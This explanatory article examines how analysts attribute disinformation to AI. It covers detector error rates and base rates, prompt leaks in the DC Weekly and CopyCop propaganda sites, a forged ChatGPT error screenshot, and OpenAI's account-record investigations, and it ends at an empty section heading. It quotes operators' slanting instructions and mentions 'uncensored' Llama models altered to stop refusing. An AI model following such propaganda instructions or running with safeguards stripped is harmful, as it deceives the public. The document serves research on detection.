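# How analysts attribute disinformation to AI, and how often they get it wrong

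## What it means to attribute content to AI, and how errors are counted

Attributing content to AI means claiming that an AI system produced or altered a particular text, image, recording or video. Researchers, social media companies, news organisations and governments have routinely made such claims since generative AI tools came into wide public use at the end of 2022. Many concern influence operations, which are coordinated, deceptive attempts to sway opinion by people who hide their involvement. For example, an analyst might find a cluster of fake news sites, or a hundred accounts with oddly flawless profile pictures, and conclude that AI made the material. Other people repeat the conclusion, and it ends up in threat statistics, platform rules and news reports. Some of these conclusions turn out to be misattributions, meaning that later evidence shows them to be wrong. It is hard to establish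 how often that happens, partly because people mean different things when they attribute content to AI.

### Three separate claims

An announcement can contain up to three claims. An AI attribution is the claim that AI produced or altered the content. A model attribution names the AI model used. An actor attribution names the people or state behind the content, however they made it.

A 2024 case shows that identifying the AI tool behind content is separate from identifying who is responsible for it. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), an investigative unit of the Atlantic Council think tank, studied a campaign on X in which more than 100 accounts used lifelike profile pictures. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* attributes the pictures to AI because the faces looked unnaturally perfect and, in a few cases, the fingers were wrong.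 The investigators guessed that the model was Midjourney, a commercial image generator, because some of the same male faces recurred across accounts with slight variations, and Midjourney lets users vary a character in that way. None of this evidence identified who ran the campaign. Meta and OpenAI later attributed it to STOIC, an Israeli marketing firm, and press reporting then revealed that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid for it. The finding about STOIC does not depend on the Midjourney guess, and proving that Midjourney made every picture would not have identified STOIC, since anyone can buy a subscription.

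Model attribution is probably the least reliable of these claims when it rests on the content alone. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which model had written a set of French propaganda articles. Their method pointed to Meta's Llama 3 family, which other investigators had already named, but also to models from the French company Mistral, which nobody had suspected.

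Actor attribution has a longer history and its own methods. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence into technical traces such as domain registrations and IP addresses, patterns of behaviour such as synchronised posting, and context such as narratives and timing. The resulting attribution can be vague ("actors based in this country") or very precise (named individuals working for a named organisation on a government's behalf). Analysts state it as a probability. On the British government's scale, for example, "unlikely" means 25 to 35% and "highly likely" means 80 to 90%. Microsoft's *MTAC Attribution Model for Influence* (2024) also calls for a stated level of confidence, from low to high, and relies mostly on public evidence, supplemented by the company's own data. Hardly any of this evidence helps to establish how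 a given picture or paragraph was made.

Readers can confuse the claims even when official figures report them separately. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), reported that one in four of the incidents it detected in 2025 involved AI tools and, separately, attributed 35% of incidents to Russia or China. These figures do not show that Russia and China were behind the incidents that involved AI.

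### How much AI makes something "AI-made"

There is no agreed definition of AI-generated text. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) collects several from the literature. One covers any text "produced, modified, or extended by a machine", which would include a human essay that a chatbot had proofread. Others cover only text that a model generates.

One article from the French propaganda set shows why the difference matters in practice. The set comes from CopyCop, a network of fake news sites that a pro-Russian operation known as Storm-1516 uses to spread its stories. The article is about Ghislaine Maxwell, the associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and whoever published it forgot to delete the AI model's ten-point checklist from the top of the page. According to the checklist, the model had isolated the main text of an existing article, rewritten it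 in French, and removed references to other media such as *Le Point*. It had also added condemnations of President Macron and President Zelensky, and praise for President Putin. One instruction was to focus on France's economic problems if the original mentioned them. The original did not, but the model added a critique of global economic systems anyway.

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) lists several things that "AI-made" could mean, and the table applies four of them to the Maxwell article. The last two columns cover hypothetical versions in which a person wrote the same article and used a model only for a smaller job.

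| Meaning of "AI-made" | The article as published | Human article, AI translation | Human article, AI grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some machine-produced words remain in the text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model produced most of the words | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model wrote the first draft | Doubtful, since it reworked an existing article | No | No |
| The main argument came from a model | Mostly no, since the instructions dictated it | No | No |

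Only an article that a model wrote from a one-line request would get a clear yes in every row. The right row depends on why someone is asking. An analyst who wants to know whether an operation uses AI at all needs only the first row. A reader who wants to know whether a human decided to attack Macron needs the last row, where the accurate answer is that a human did.

Published totals also depend on the definition. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,507 newspaper articles through Pangram, a commercial detector that sorts texts into human-written, mixed and AI-generated. Pangram classed 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed. The headline figure of 9.1% therefore includes a large group of articles for which, as the researchers point out, nobody can tell what role AI played. They also decline to say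 who or what wrote any individual article, a caution that news stories rarely repeat.

### The kinds of evidence

**Style and visual cues.** The oldest method is to look closely for flaws such as six-fingered hands, gibberish on protest signs and mismatched earrings. These cues soon become unreliable. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *AI Detection Reporting Guide* describes an experienced fact-checker who declared an AI image authentic because the hand in it had five fingers. In text, analysts look for words and constructions that AI favours. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that "notably" appeared 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text. That difference is real across large collections of text, but it is weak evidence about any one writer, who may happen to like the word.

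A **detector** is software that estimates whether AI made a text, image, recording or video. Nearly all large counts of AI content depend on detectors, which are fast enough to judge millions of items, as no person can.

A **prompt leak** is an instruction to an AI model, or the model's comment on its task, that a publisher leaves in the finished text. The Maxwell checklist is an unusually complete example. A leak is strong evidence of AI use because it is hard to explain otherwise. But the absence of leaks does not show that a human wrote the text, as Icard and colleagues note.

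**Company account records.** The developer of an AI model can look up what an account asked for and what the model returned. This is the most direct evidence in the field, but outsiders have to take it on trust. Smith and colleagues criticize social media platforms for announcing who was behind the networks they remove without releasing the technical data behind the decision, and the same problem applies to AI companies.

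A **provenance mark** is a watermark or signed metadata that records how a file was made. DFRLab found the visible corner mark of OpenAI's DALL-E 2 on pictures from fake Facebook profiles that promoted a pro-Kremlin party in Moldova. A missing mark proves little, because many tools don't add one and users can remove them.

### How detectors work

One of the two main approaches to detecting AI-generated text is to train a classifier. Developers collect many texts that they know to be human and many that they know to be AI-generated, and adjust a model until it separates the two groups. The result depends on which texts they collect. If all the AI texts came from simple requests to a chatbot, the classifier has learned to recognise that sort of text, and it is hard to predict how it will classify a human article that a chatbot lightly revised.

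The other approach needs no labelled examples. It rests on the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The detector feeds the suspect text to such a model, one word at a time, and notes the probability p that the model gave to each word that actually came next. Text that another model wrote tends to consist of likely words. The usual summary is the text's perplexity, which for a text of N words is

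perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) ]

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words at each step. Low perplexity counts as a sign of AI. Binoculars, one of the newer methods, takes a ratio of two such measurements from a pair of language models, which helps with texts that are predictable merely because of their subject.

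The weakness of the approach is that people write predictable prose too. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of a set of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, so using AI had made the essays look more human to the detectors. These rates come from early detectors and do not apply to current ones, but the experiment shows that predictability and machine origin are different properties.

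Both kinds of detector produce a score, and a threshold turns that score into a verdict. EditLens, a detector that also tries to recognise AI editing, treats scores below 0.16 as human, scores from 0.16 to 0.63 as edited and scores above 0.63 as AI-generated. Raising a threshold produces fewer wrongful flags but more misses. Scores are easy to misread because "98% AI" might be the probability that AI wrote the text, the share of sentences that look AI-like, or an internal number rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Schnell in effect advises asking what the percentage measures.

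There is also a floor under the errors, which Schnell derives from standard decision theory. Imagine that we knew exactly how likely every possible text was to come from a human source, and how likely to come from an AI source. The best possible detector would pick the likelier source each time. If AI and human texts are equally common, its average error would be

smallest possible error = ½ × (1 − TV)

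where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sources produce the same texts with the same frequencies and 1 when they have no text in common. With a TV of 0.9, even a perfect detector gets one text in twenty wrong. Longer texts usually give it more to work with. Geng and Poibeau note that detectors do worse on short ones, which is unfortunate for anyone who studies social media posts.

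### Counting the errors

The false positive rate is the share of human-made or authentic items that a detector or analyst wrongly judges to be AI-generated. The false negative rate is the share of AI-generated items that pass as human-made or authentic. The base rate is the true share of AI-generated items in the material being examined. Ground truth is independent knowledge of how an item was made, and none of these three rates can be measured without it.

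Suppose an analyst has 10,000 posts, AI made 2% of them, and the detector catches 90% of AI-made posts. The detector then flags 180 of the 200 AI-made posts. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 98 of the 9,800 human posts, so 65% of its 278 flags are right. If its false positive rate is 5%, it flags 490 human posts, and only 27% of its flags are right. The last row of the table keeps the 5% rate but assumes that AI made half of the posts.

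| True AI share | False positive rate | AI posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Total flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 180 | 98 | 278 | 65% |
| 2% | 5% | 180 | 490 | 670 | 27% |
| 50% | 5% | 4,500 | 250 | 4,750 | 95% |

A detector that does very well in a test with equal numbers of human and AI texts can still be wrong about most of the texts it flags where AI text is rare. Image detectors have the same problem. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) works through a case in which AI made 1% of the images in a stream, and finds that nearly nine in ten alerts from one combination of detectors would be false.

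Errors distort the totals as well as the individual verdicts. In the first row the analyst would report 278 AI posts where there are 200, and in the second row 670. An analyst who knows both error rates can correct the total, as the better large-scale studies do, but the correction can't show which of the 278 flags are wrong.

Investigators of influence operations can reply to this that they seldom scan random posts. They look at a network they already suspect, where the base rate may be closer to the last row than to the first, and they have dozens of posts per account. The argument about the base rate is sound as long as the suspicion rests on something other than the style of the posts. Having many posts per account helps less than it seems to, because a detector that misreads one person's careful second-language English will probably misread all of that person's posts. Twenty flags on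 one account are therefore nowhere near twenty independent pieces of evidence.

False positive rates vary widely between detectors. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written between 2018 and 2022, essentially before ChatGPT. Their false positive rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars through 25.2% for Fast-DetectGPT to 100% for one of the older methods. All the detectors ran on default settings, and better thresholds would presumably have improved some of the worst. The study also compared each manuscript with a version that a professional human editor had polished. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate to 31.6% and cut that of another detector, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%, although no AI had written either version.

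The commercial products do much better on clean material. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and its competitor GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 fully AI-generated ones. This is good evidence that they are far ahead of the older tools. But 200 human texts are too few to show which row of the table an analyst is in, because a detector with a real false positive rate of 1% would still flag none of them about 13% of the time. Chatbots did much worse when asked whether a text was AI-generated. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), one generation of language models wrongly flagged 36.5% of human texts and missed between 39.6% and 48.1% of the AI-generated ones.

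Partial AI involvement makes all of these rates harder to interpret. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes a test on abstracts of scientific papers from 2013 to 2015, which can safely be assumed to be human-written. GPTZero flagged none of the originals. After a language model had lightly edited them, GPTZero flagged 38% and Pangram 64%. Pangram's 64% is a terrible false positive rate if a lightly edited abstract counts as human-written, but a mediocre detection rate if it counts as AI-made. University application essays written before ChatGPT show a milder version of the effect. According to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's false positive rate on them was very low when only the plain "AI" label counted, and about ten times higher when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and low-confidence results.

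### Why the error rate of real investigations is rarely known

All the rates above come from material whose origin the researchers knew, either because the text was older than the AI tools or because they had generated it themselves. Someone looking at a suspicious network in 2026 can't use either method. The abstracts study had the same problem with recent papers. Pangram flagged 14.9% of the unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%, but some of the scientists had surely used AI, so nobody can say how many of those flags were mistakes.

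Attributions are harder to check in influence operations, because only the people who made the material know how they did it, and they have every reason to keep quiet. Even counts of prompt leaks can be hard to verify. Icard and colleagues used a language model to find leaks in their 2,646 articles and had no human-labelled sample to check it against, so they describe their counts as approximate. An analyst's "highly likely" is also a judgement, and somebody would have to check the outcomes of many past cases to learn whether such judgements are right 80 to 90% of the time. I know of no such record for AI attributions among these works. The known errors are a poor substitute, because they come to light mostly when the accused is a real person who can produce a draft, an original file or a witness. An anonymous account that a platform wrongly removed has nobody to defend it, and nobody complains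 about an AI-made post that passed as human.

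## Instructions left in published articles: DC Weekly and CopyCop

Researchers at Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub had a rare chance to compare an influence operation's work before and after it adopted AI. They studied DC Weekly, a website that posed as a Washington news outlet. For more than two years, the site copied other outlets' articles almost word for word. In September 2023 it began rewriting them instead, and a few of the rewritten articles still contained remarks from the AI model that had produced them.

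DC Weekly existed to plant invented stories. One of them, in October 2023, was that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had spent $1.1 million at Cartier in New York. It began in a video of a supposed former Cartier intern, passed through West African news sites, and then appeared on DC Weekly as if American reporters had written it. Linvill and Warren traced a dozen stories along much the same route in *Infektion's Evolution* (2023). DC Weekly had published over 40,000 articles by mid-November 2023. Nearly all the others were ordinary news that made the planted stories look respectable, and the AI text turned up in these articles.

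### How the researchers dated the switch

The researchers traced every story DC Weekly published before 20 September 2023 to a small set of other websites, mainly the Russian state broadcaster RT and the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit. The operators did little more than replace the original site's name with their own, so some articles introduced Jim Hoft, who founded The Gateway Pundit, as the founder of DC Weekly.

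From 20 September, searches for the wording of the new stories found nothing, but the researchers could still match many of them to an article that another outlet, usually Fox News, had published the same day. The facts, people, quotations and pictures were the same. The new stories were about 200 words long, with an introduction and a summary. Lawfare's *New Russian Disinformation Campaigns Prove the Past Is Prequel* gives one example, in which a Fox News report on the copyright problems of AI became a DC Weekly article on plagiarism by AI platforms, under the byline of a reporter who does not exist.

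All of this shows that Fox News stories were being rewritten, and text left in some of the articles makes it very unlikely that human writers did the work. On the first day, an article about Senator Tammy Baldwin ended with a note that it "has been generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model". Two weeks later, a report on an execution in Florida ended with a statement that it did not mention Fox News, "as per the given instructions". Linvill and Warren estimate that fewer than 1% of the stories contained such text.

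The leaks also told the researchers what to look for in the other 99% of articles. A note under a 9 October article about Hamas rocket attacks described the slant the model had applied, which was meant to make Republicans, Donald Trump and Ron DeSantis look good and Democrats, President Biden, big corporations and "big pharma" look bad. Linvill and Warren then found dozens of stories about the Israel-Hamas war with sneering references to corporations and drug companies, although the underlying reports had nothing to do with either. A human propagandist told to dislike drug companies would hardly bring them into a story about Gaza, but a program that attaches the same instructions to every article would do it constantly. These references are probably the best evidence in the case, since they appear in articles that contain no leak.

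On the first day, a weather report on Hurricane Lee also became an exposé of how Fox profited from fear, and a feel-good piece about a 9/11 ceremony became an attack on hollow words. Three later articles ended with a "score explanation" that rated the story's importance at 75, and the researchers infer that a model also helped choose which stories to rewrite. They used a detector, GPTZero, only on the site's "About Us" page, where it labelled all 17 sentences as AI-written.

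Large-scale rewriting began on 20 September, but the operators may have used AI earlier. Linvill and Warren found an article from 2 May 2023 that seems to be an abbreviated translation of a Dutch text published the same day, which they take as some evidence that the operators were already using AI to translate.

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, then used the switch as a natural experiment. They had downloaded the site's posts through its publishing software after they identified the operation but before they exposed it, so the operators had little reason to clean up first. The numbering of the posts suggested that only a handful were missing. The analysis covers 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as before. The researchers based this figure on the busier part of the earlier period,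 because the site had slowed down sharply in the two months before the switch and a comparison with those months would have exaggerated the effect. (One passage in the paper puts the change "on or near the 23rd", but the analysis uses the 20th, the day of the first leak.)

The range of topics widened too. In a survey experiment with 880 American adults, those who read articles from after the switch found the site about as credible as those who read older ones did.

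Wack and colleagues say they cannot rule out that other things inside the operation changed at the same time, or that the shift in topics was an accident. The first caveat matters more than it may seem to, because copying an article word for word takes even less work than having a model rewrite it. A shortage of writers therefore can't have held the site to the 400 or so stories a week that it had published for much of its life. The operators may have had more money or ambition by the autumn, or AI may have helped mainly by disguising the text, so that they could take stories from Fox News without readers recognising it. The 2.4 figure is therefore a shaky estimate of AI's effect, though it is a good measurement of the overall change at the site, and these doubts don't affect the dating.

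### The French articles

Within days of DC Weekly's exposure in December 2023, its operators had replaced it with a new site, clearstory.news. By March 2024 the network had about a dozen sites with more than 19,000 articles between them, not counting DC Weekly's, according to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024). Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, named the network CopyCop and tied it to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Russia in 2016. On one site that posed as a British outlet, its analysts found over 90 articles containing the same instruction to rewrite the piece "taking a conservative stance against the liberal policies of the Macron administration". All of these articles drew on two French-language outlets, *La Croix* and TV5Monde.

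Icard and colleagues studied the network's later activity in France. They collected 2,646 articles from 84 sites, covering the year from December 2024. The sites were going offline as the researchers worked, so the collection includes only the articles they could still reach. For comparison, they took 2,385 articles on similar subjects from the press group that publishes *Ouest-France*, one of the country's main dailies.

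To find leaks, Icard and colleagues gave each article to a language model, Qwen3.6, with definitions and examples of three kinds of leak, and had it assign at most one kind per article. It flagged 238 articles, 9% of the total, on 50 of the 84 sites.

| Kind of leak | Articles | Share of all articles | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on the task | 115 | 4.3% | A note that the original article does not mention Macron |
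| Persona | 81 | 3.1% | A claim to be an expert with over 30 years of experience |
| Stray English | 42 | 1.6% | "But may be que" |

No human checked these counts, so they are approximate. The three kinds also differ a lot in strength as evidence. A comment on the task is hard to explain unless a model wrote it. The persona cases are weaker because they come mainly from a single website, and human authors of bad web copy also claim thirty years of experience.

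The stray English is the most doubtful evidence. Some of it is a French-English mishmash that no French writer would produce. But one of the paper's examples is the sentence "Subscribe to get the latest posts sent to your email", which Icard and colleagues attribute to a model falling back on its training data. The same sentence is the default text of a sign-up box in Jetpack, a very common add-on for WordPress, the publishing software that most of the network's sites use, so the example may well be a false positive. Since the English cases are scattered across many sites, some of the 50 sites may be on the list only because of text like this. The 115 comments are more reliable evidence, and they are sufficient without the stray English.

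The second kind of evidence is repetition. After removing exact duplicates, Icard and colleagues counted the articles that shared more than half of their sentences with another article in the same collection. Nearly 10% of the propaganda articles did, compared with 2.5% of the mainstream ones. The median propaganda article has 14 sentences, so a typical pair has at least eight in common. Repetition on this scale is good evidence of a single production process but much weaker evidence of AI, because operators who pasted the same human-written story into several sites with small changes would produce the same pattern.

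The third is the checklist in the Maxwell article. The researchers wanted to know whether the same instructions had shaped the others. They matched the points to things they could measure:

- The checklist forbade mention of other media. Quotations made up 11% of the sentences in an average propaganda article and 32% in a mainstream one.
- It demanded condemnation of Macron, Zelensky and Ukraine's military leaders. The propaganda articles scored higher for subjective language (0.54 against 0.48) and lower for objectivity (0.55 against 0.74).
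- It asked for a focus on France's economic problems. The propaganda articles were more negative overall, and grew more negative towards the end.

The match is real, but articles written by people would show it too, because propagandists have long quoted little and complained a lot. Icard and colleagues acknowledge that their two collections differ in several ways at once, including whether people or AI wrote the articles and whether they are journalism or propaganda. The mentions of drug companies in DC Weekly's war coverage are more convincing evidence of AI because readers would not expect them there. The French checklist's instruction to speak well of Putin would allow the same kind of test, because it put praise of him into a story unrelated to Russia. Counting such cases in the other 2,645 articles would show whether the instruction was standard, but the study did not do this.

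### Which model wrote the articles

Wack and colleagues accept from the note under the Baldwin article that DC Weekly used GPT-3. This is weak evidence, because a language model can't inspect itself to find out which model it is. Unless someone has put its name into its instructions or trained it to give the right one, it produces whatever name its training data makes likely, and a great deal of text on the web connects the phrase "AI language model" with OpenAI. The rest of the note is plainly invented. It warns readers that the opinions in the article may not reflect the official policies of Fox News, which did not publish it, so there is little reason to trust the note's first sentence.

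The name may still be roughly right. ChatGPT was the obvious tool in the autumn of 2023, and Recorded Future judged in 2024 that the network was "very likely" using OpenAI's models. OpenAI could in principle check this against its account records, but outsiders can't.

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) names a different model family for 2025, Llama 3, which Meta lets anyone download and run. An article from February 2025 on one of the fake American sites contained a model's statement that its knowledge ended in January 2023. At a round table in Moscow a month earlier, Dougan had complained that Western models were no good for amplifying Russian news and had mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama, meaning one altered to stop refusing requests. In an interview with French television, a script on his screen used Ollama, a program for running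 models on one's own machines. The analysts looked for a Llama model whose training data ended close to January 2023, found one with a date of March 2023, and named its two most popular uncensored versions as candidates.

The last step is a guess based on popularity, and the January 2023 date is another statement by a model about itself. Recorded Future partly acknowledges this problem when it notes that such dates can be inexact. It describes the candidates as versions of Llama 3.1, whereas Icard and colleagues describe both as adaptations of the older Llama 3. Meta's published cut-off is March 2023 for the small Llama 3 and December 2023 for Llama 3.1, so the argument from dates works only for the older model. Recorded Future also calls the two models "likely" in its key findings, but says in the technical section that one of them is "potentially" in use.

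The evidence is therefore mostly Dougan's own account, and he is not a reliable witness. He long claimed to work independently of the Russian state. But *American creating deepfakes targeting Harris works with Russian intel, documents show* (Belton, 2024) reports, based on Russian documents that a European intelligence service obtained, that an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, funded him.

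There is better evidence that the operators ran their own models. Belton's story, which the Sun Journal also carried, describes a new server and AI generator that Dougan began using with the GRU's help in the summer of 2024. According to GZERO Media's *Questions remain after sanctions on a Russian disinformation network*, the US Treasury later sanctioned a Moscow organisation that it said had built a server for generative AI tools to avoid detection by foreign hosting companies. If the operators moved from a commercial service to their own machines that summer, the attributions to OpenAI for the early sites and Llama for the later ones could both be correct.

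Icard and colleagues tried to test the Llama claim without relying on Dougan's statements or a model's output about it. They used RAIDAR, a method based on the observation that a language model asked to improve a text makes fewer changes if a model wrote the text, because the wording is already close to what the model would produce.

1. The researchers picked seven models. Three were the Llama models under suspicion: Meta's standard version and the two uncensored ones. The other four were Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Zephyr, which nobody had linked to the network.
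2. Each model rewrote every article in both collections seven times, in response to seven slightly different French requests such as "Polish this text in French."
3. For each rewrite, they counted the edits (inserted, deleted or substituted characters) needed to turn the original into the new version, and converted the count into a similarity score:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer text)

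4. They averaged the seven scores for each article and compared the propaganda with the mainstream press, separately for each model.

If a rewrite of a 1,000-character article is no longer than the original and takes 300 edits, the similarity is 0.7. If one of the suspected models wrote the propaganda, that model should change the propaganda less than it changes the human journalism.

All three Llama models did so, but Mistral and Zephyr did too, and the gap was widest for Mistral. Gemma showed the opposite pattern, and Qwen showed no significant difference.

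The Mistral result is not very surprising, because Zephyr is adapted from Mistral and the two models' results are far from independent. More importantly, the test measures how natural a model rates a text, and models with similar designs and overlapping training data tend to rate similar phrasing as natural. Icard and colleagues interpret the result as a signal shared by related Llama and Mistral models, but they leave open the possibility that the operators used both. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

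The test has other weaknesses as an attribution method. It can only rank the models on its list, which included no OpenAI model. The difference between the two collections accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the scores, so the test cannot identify which model wrote a given article. The articles in the two collections also differ in length and in how much they quote, and a model may rewrite long articles full of quotations more heavily regardless of who wrote them. The reversed result for Gemma is evidence against the simplest version of that explanation, because if one collection were just easier to leave unchanged, every model should have rewritten it less.

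The researchers did not test the method on articles whose source model they knew. They could have had each of the seven models write a few hundred articles from the leaked checklist, then checked whether the method identified the right one. That would have taken a lot of processor time, since the existing test alone averaged 95.5 hours per model. Without this check, nobody knows how often the method attributes Llama's writing to a Mistral model.

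### What a leak proves

For a single article, a leak proves that a model processed the text before publication, and it often shows what the model was asked to do. A comment about what "the original article" contains means there was an original, so the facts may come from a real journalist and only the slant from the operation. A leak doesn't show whether a person edited the result. It doesn't show motive either, since a careless but honest local newspaper can leave one too.

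A leaked instruction is more dependable evidence of what the operators asked for than the model's comment on it. The sentence about Macron that appeared in over 90 articles is almost certainly what the operators typed, since independent paraphrases would not match. But several DC Weekly articles ended with a remark that the piece was impartial, and Linvill and Warren could not tell whether the operators had asked for a neutral version or the model had ignored an order to slant it.

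A leak shows that a site's operators used AI in their production process. Extending that finding to the site's other articles takes more evidence, such as the abrupt change in DC Weekly's wording or the misplaced drug companies. Even then, the articles that matter most may be exceptions. In 2024 Recorded Future distinguished AI-rewritten filler from a small number of targeted stories that it believed people had produced, such as one claiming that Zelensky had bought King Charles's former house. "DC Weekly was AI-generated" could therefore be accurate for nearly all of its articles after September 2023 but wrong for the stories that the site existed to spread. That distinction was less clear by June 2025, when an "exclusive" on another of the network's sites, about a supposed Russian plan for massive retaliation against Ukraine, ended with a model's remark that its rewrite aimed to be clear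 and concise.

Leaks can also help to connect sites. The slant described in DC Weekly's note of October 2023 reappears almost item by item in an artefact that Recorded Future found on a CopyCop site in 2024, including the cynical tone, DeSantis and big pharma. Two unrelated operators are unlikely to have arrived at such similar lists separately, although one could have copied the other. Recorded Future did not need to rely on this match, because its analysts also tied the sites together through shared security certificates and a server that tracked visitors to twelve of them, and they found one underlying server in Russia. This technical evidence would link the sites just as well if people had written every word. It is also the main evidence linking the 34 sites in the French collection on which the search found no leak.

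Those 34 sites may be as thoroughly AI-made as the other 50. On DC Weekly after the switch, a model apparently rewrote nearly all of the news, and over 99% of the articles still contained no leak. Suppose that a model writes everything on a site and leaves a trace in a fraction r of the articles, independently each time. The chance that a site with n articles shows no trace at all is

P(no leak) = (1 − r)ⁿ

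The median French site had 25 articles in the collection. At a leak rate of 1%, as on DC Weekly, 78% of sites that size would have no leaks. At 4.3%, the share of French articles that contained comments on the task, a third would have none. Leaks come in clusters, because one bad setting can affect a whole batch, so sites without leaks would be even more common.

A careful operator can remove leaks by searching for phrases such as "Please note" before publishing, so leaks mostly expose careless operators, and perhaps those with poor models. Recorded Future suggests that uncensoring a model damages its ability to follow instructions, and found articles in which the model mishandled a request to format its answer as data. A change in the number of leaks is therefore very weak evidence of whether propagandists are using more AI.

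### Forged leaks

Anyone can type "as an AI language model" into a text, and at least one forgery of this kind has been very successful. On 18 June 2024, an X account that had been arguing for Donald Trump posted what looked like an error message in computer code. The message indicated that the account's ChatGPT credits had run out, and it included an instruction in Russian to argue in support of Trump. It naturally looked as though a Russian troll had forgotten to pay the bill. The Daily Dot's *‘FSB forgot to pay its bill’* reported that the account appeared to be AI-run and part of an apparent influence operation.

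In October 2024 OpenAI established that the message was a fake. According to OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024), the code was invalid, got the model's name wrong, and could not have come from the company's systems. Someone had apparently written it by hand, and the activity probably originated in the United States. But OpenAI's models had written the account's earlier posts, which started arguments about subjects from motorcycles to whether the earth is flat. The people who shared the screenshot were right that the account used AI but wrong about who was behind it, and they relied on forged evidence for both claims.

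OpenAI's account is credible even though the company has an obvious interest in denying that Russian trolls use its products. It admitted that its models had written the earlier posts, which it had no need to do. Part of the evidence was also public. On the day of the post, a user note on X, preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), pointed out that genuine errors from OpenAI have a different format. The correction spread much less widely than the joke. The original post got five reposts, while posts about it spread at least a thousand times further.

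Forgery is a serious possibility for CopyCop too, because Dougan likes to provoke the people who investigate him. His network has set up a parody of NewsGuard, a company that tracks its sites, and an imitation BBC page that smeared a BBC journalist who had reported on him. He could have planted a few absurd leaks for researchers to find, but he is much less likely to have planted all of them. The DC Weekly notes appeared at the bottom of dull articles that few people read, and they undermined a site that was meant to look real. Dozens of articles without notes also showed signs of the same instructions. The screenshot on X, whose only purpose was exposure, had no comparable evidence behind it.

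## Account records held by AI companies: OpenAI's threat reports

The people who shared the fake error message on X could judge only the post itself, while OpenAI could search its records of users' prompts and its models' outputs. If an output later appears on social media, the company's investigators can recognise it without judging its style.

Matching a post to account records works even on the short texts that detectors handle badly, because two people are unlikely to write the same thirty-word tweet by chance. A match also identifies the model, provided that the company that made it does the search. The records also contain information that published posts don't, such as the language of the prompts. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a hacking case in which the email address behind one ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send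 phishing messages.

### From an account to an actor

The clearest worked example is the case named "Fish Food" in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026). It concerns Rybar (Russian for "fisherman"), a network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers.

OpenAI banned a set of ChatGPT accounts whose users typically wrote prompts in Russian and asked for posts in Russian, English or Spanish. Three facts connect the users to Rybar. OpenAI's investigators found some of the posts under Rybar's own name on Telegram, X and the Rybar website. One user had generated videos promoting the brand, and the main account asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could sell to clients.

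The main user also requested batches of short comments in English. One prompt returned seven tweets, and the investigators found six of them on six different X accounts, none of which declared a connection to Rybar. Four comments from another batch appeared on four Telegram accounts, two of which quoted the other two.

The batch is much stronger evidence than one matching tweet. People often copy each other's posts, so an account that posted one AI-written tweet might have copied it from a stranger. Copying can't easily explain how six accounts came to post six different texts from one reply. Whoever supplied those accounts almost certainly got the texts, directly or indirectly, from that ChatGPT conversation. But this doesn't show that the ChatGPT user ran the X accounts, since the user could have sold the batch or passed it to a distributor. OpenAI says it can't confirm how the texts reached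 the accounts, and that the accounts also seem to have posted material its models did not write.

| Claim | OpenAI's wording | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT wrote the six tweets | Stated as fact | That the tweets exist, but not who or what wrote them |
| The ChatGPT users had ties to Rybar | "linked to" | That Rybar published the branded posts, but not the prompts |
| The users were in Russia | "likely originated in Russia", for "at least some of the accounts" | Nothing |
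| The ChatGPT user ran the X accounts | Not claimed | Whether the accounts behave like a group |

OpenAI hedges least on the AI attribution, which is the claim readers are least able to check. This is no reason to doubt the attribution, since it is also the claim for which OpenAI has the best evidence. But readers who accept it are trusting OpenAI, even if they redo the public part of the investigation.

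OpenAI's hedges are hard to interpret. Its reports use "likely", "very likely", "highly likely" and "potentially affiliated" without assigning them percentages, as the British government's scale does. A reader can put the terms in rough order but can't tell whether "very likely" and "highly likely" differ. The company sometimes declines to name an actor. In October 2025 it described Korean-language hackers whose habits matched what researchers know of North Korean groups, but wrote that it could not make the attribution itself.

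### Users as witnesses

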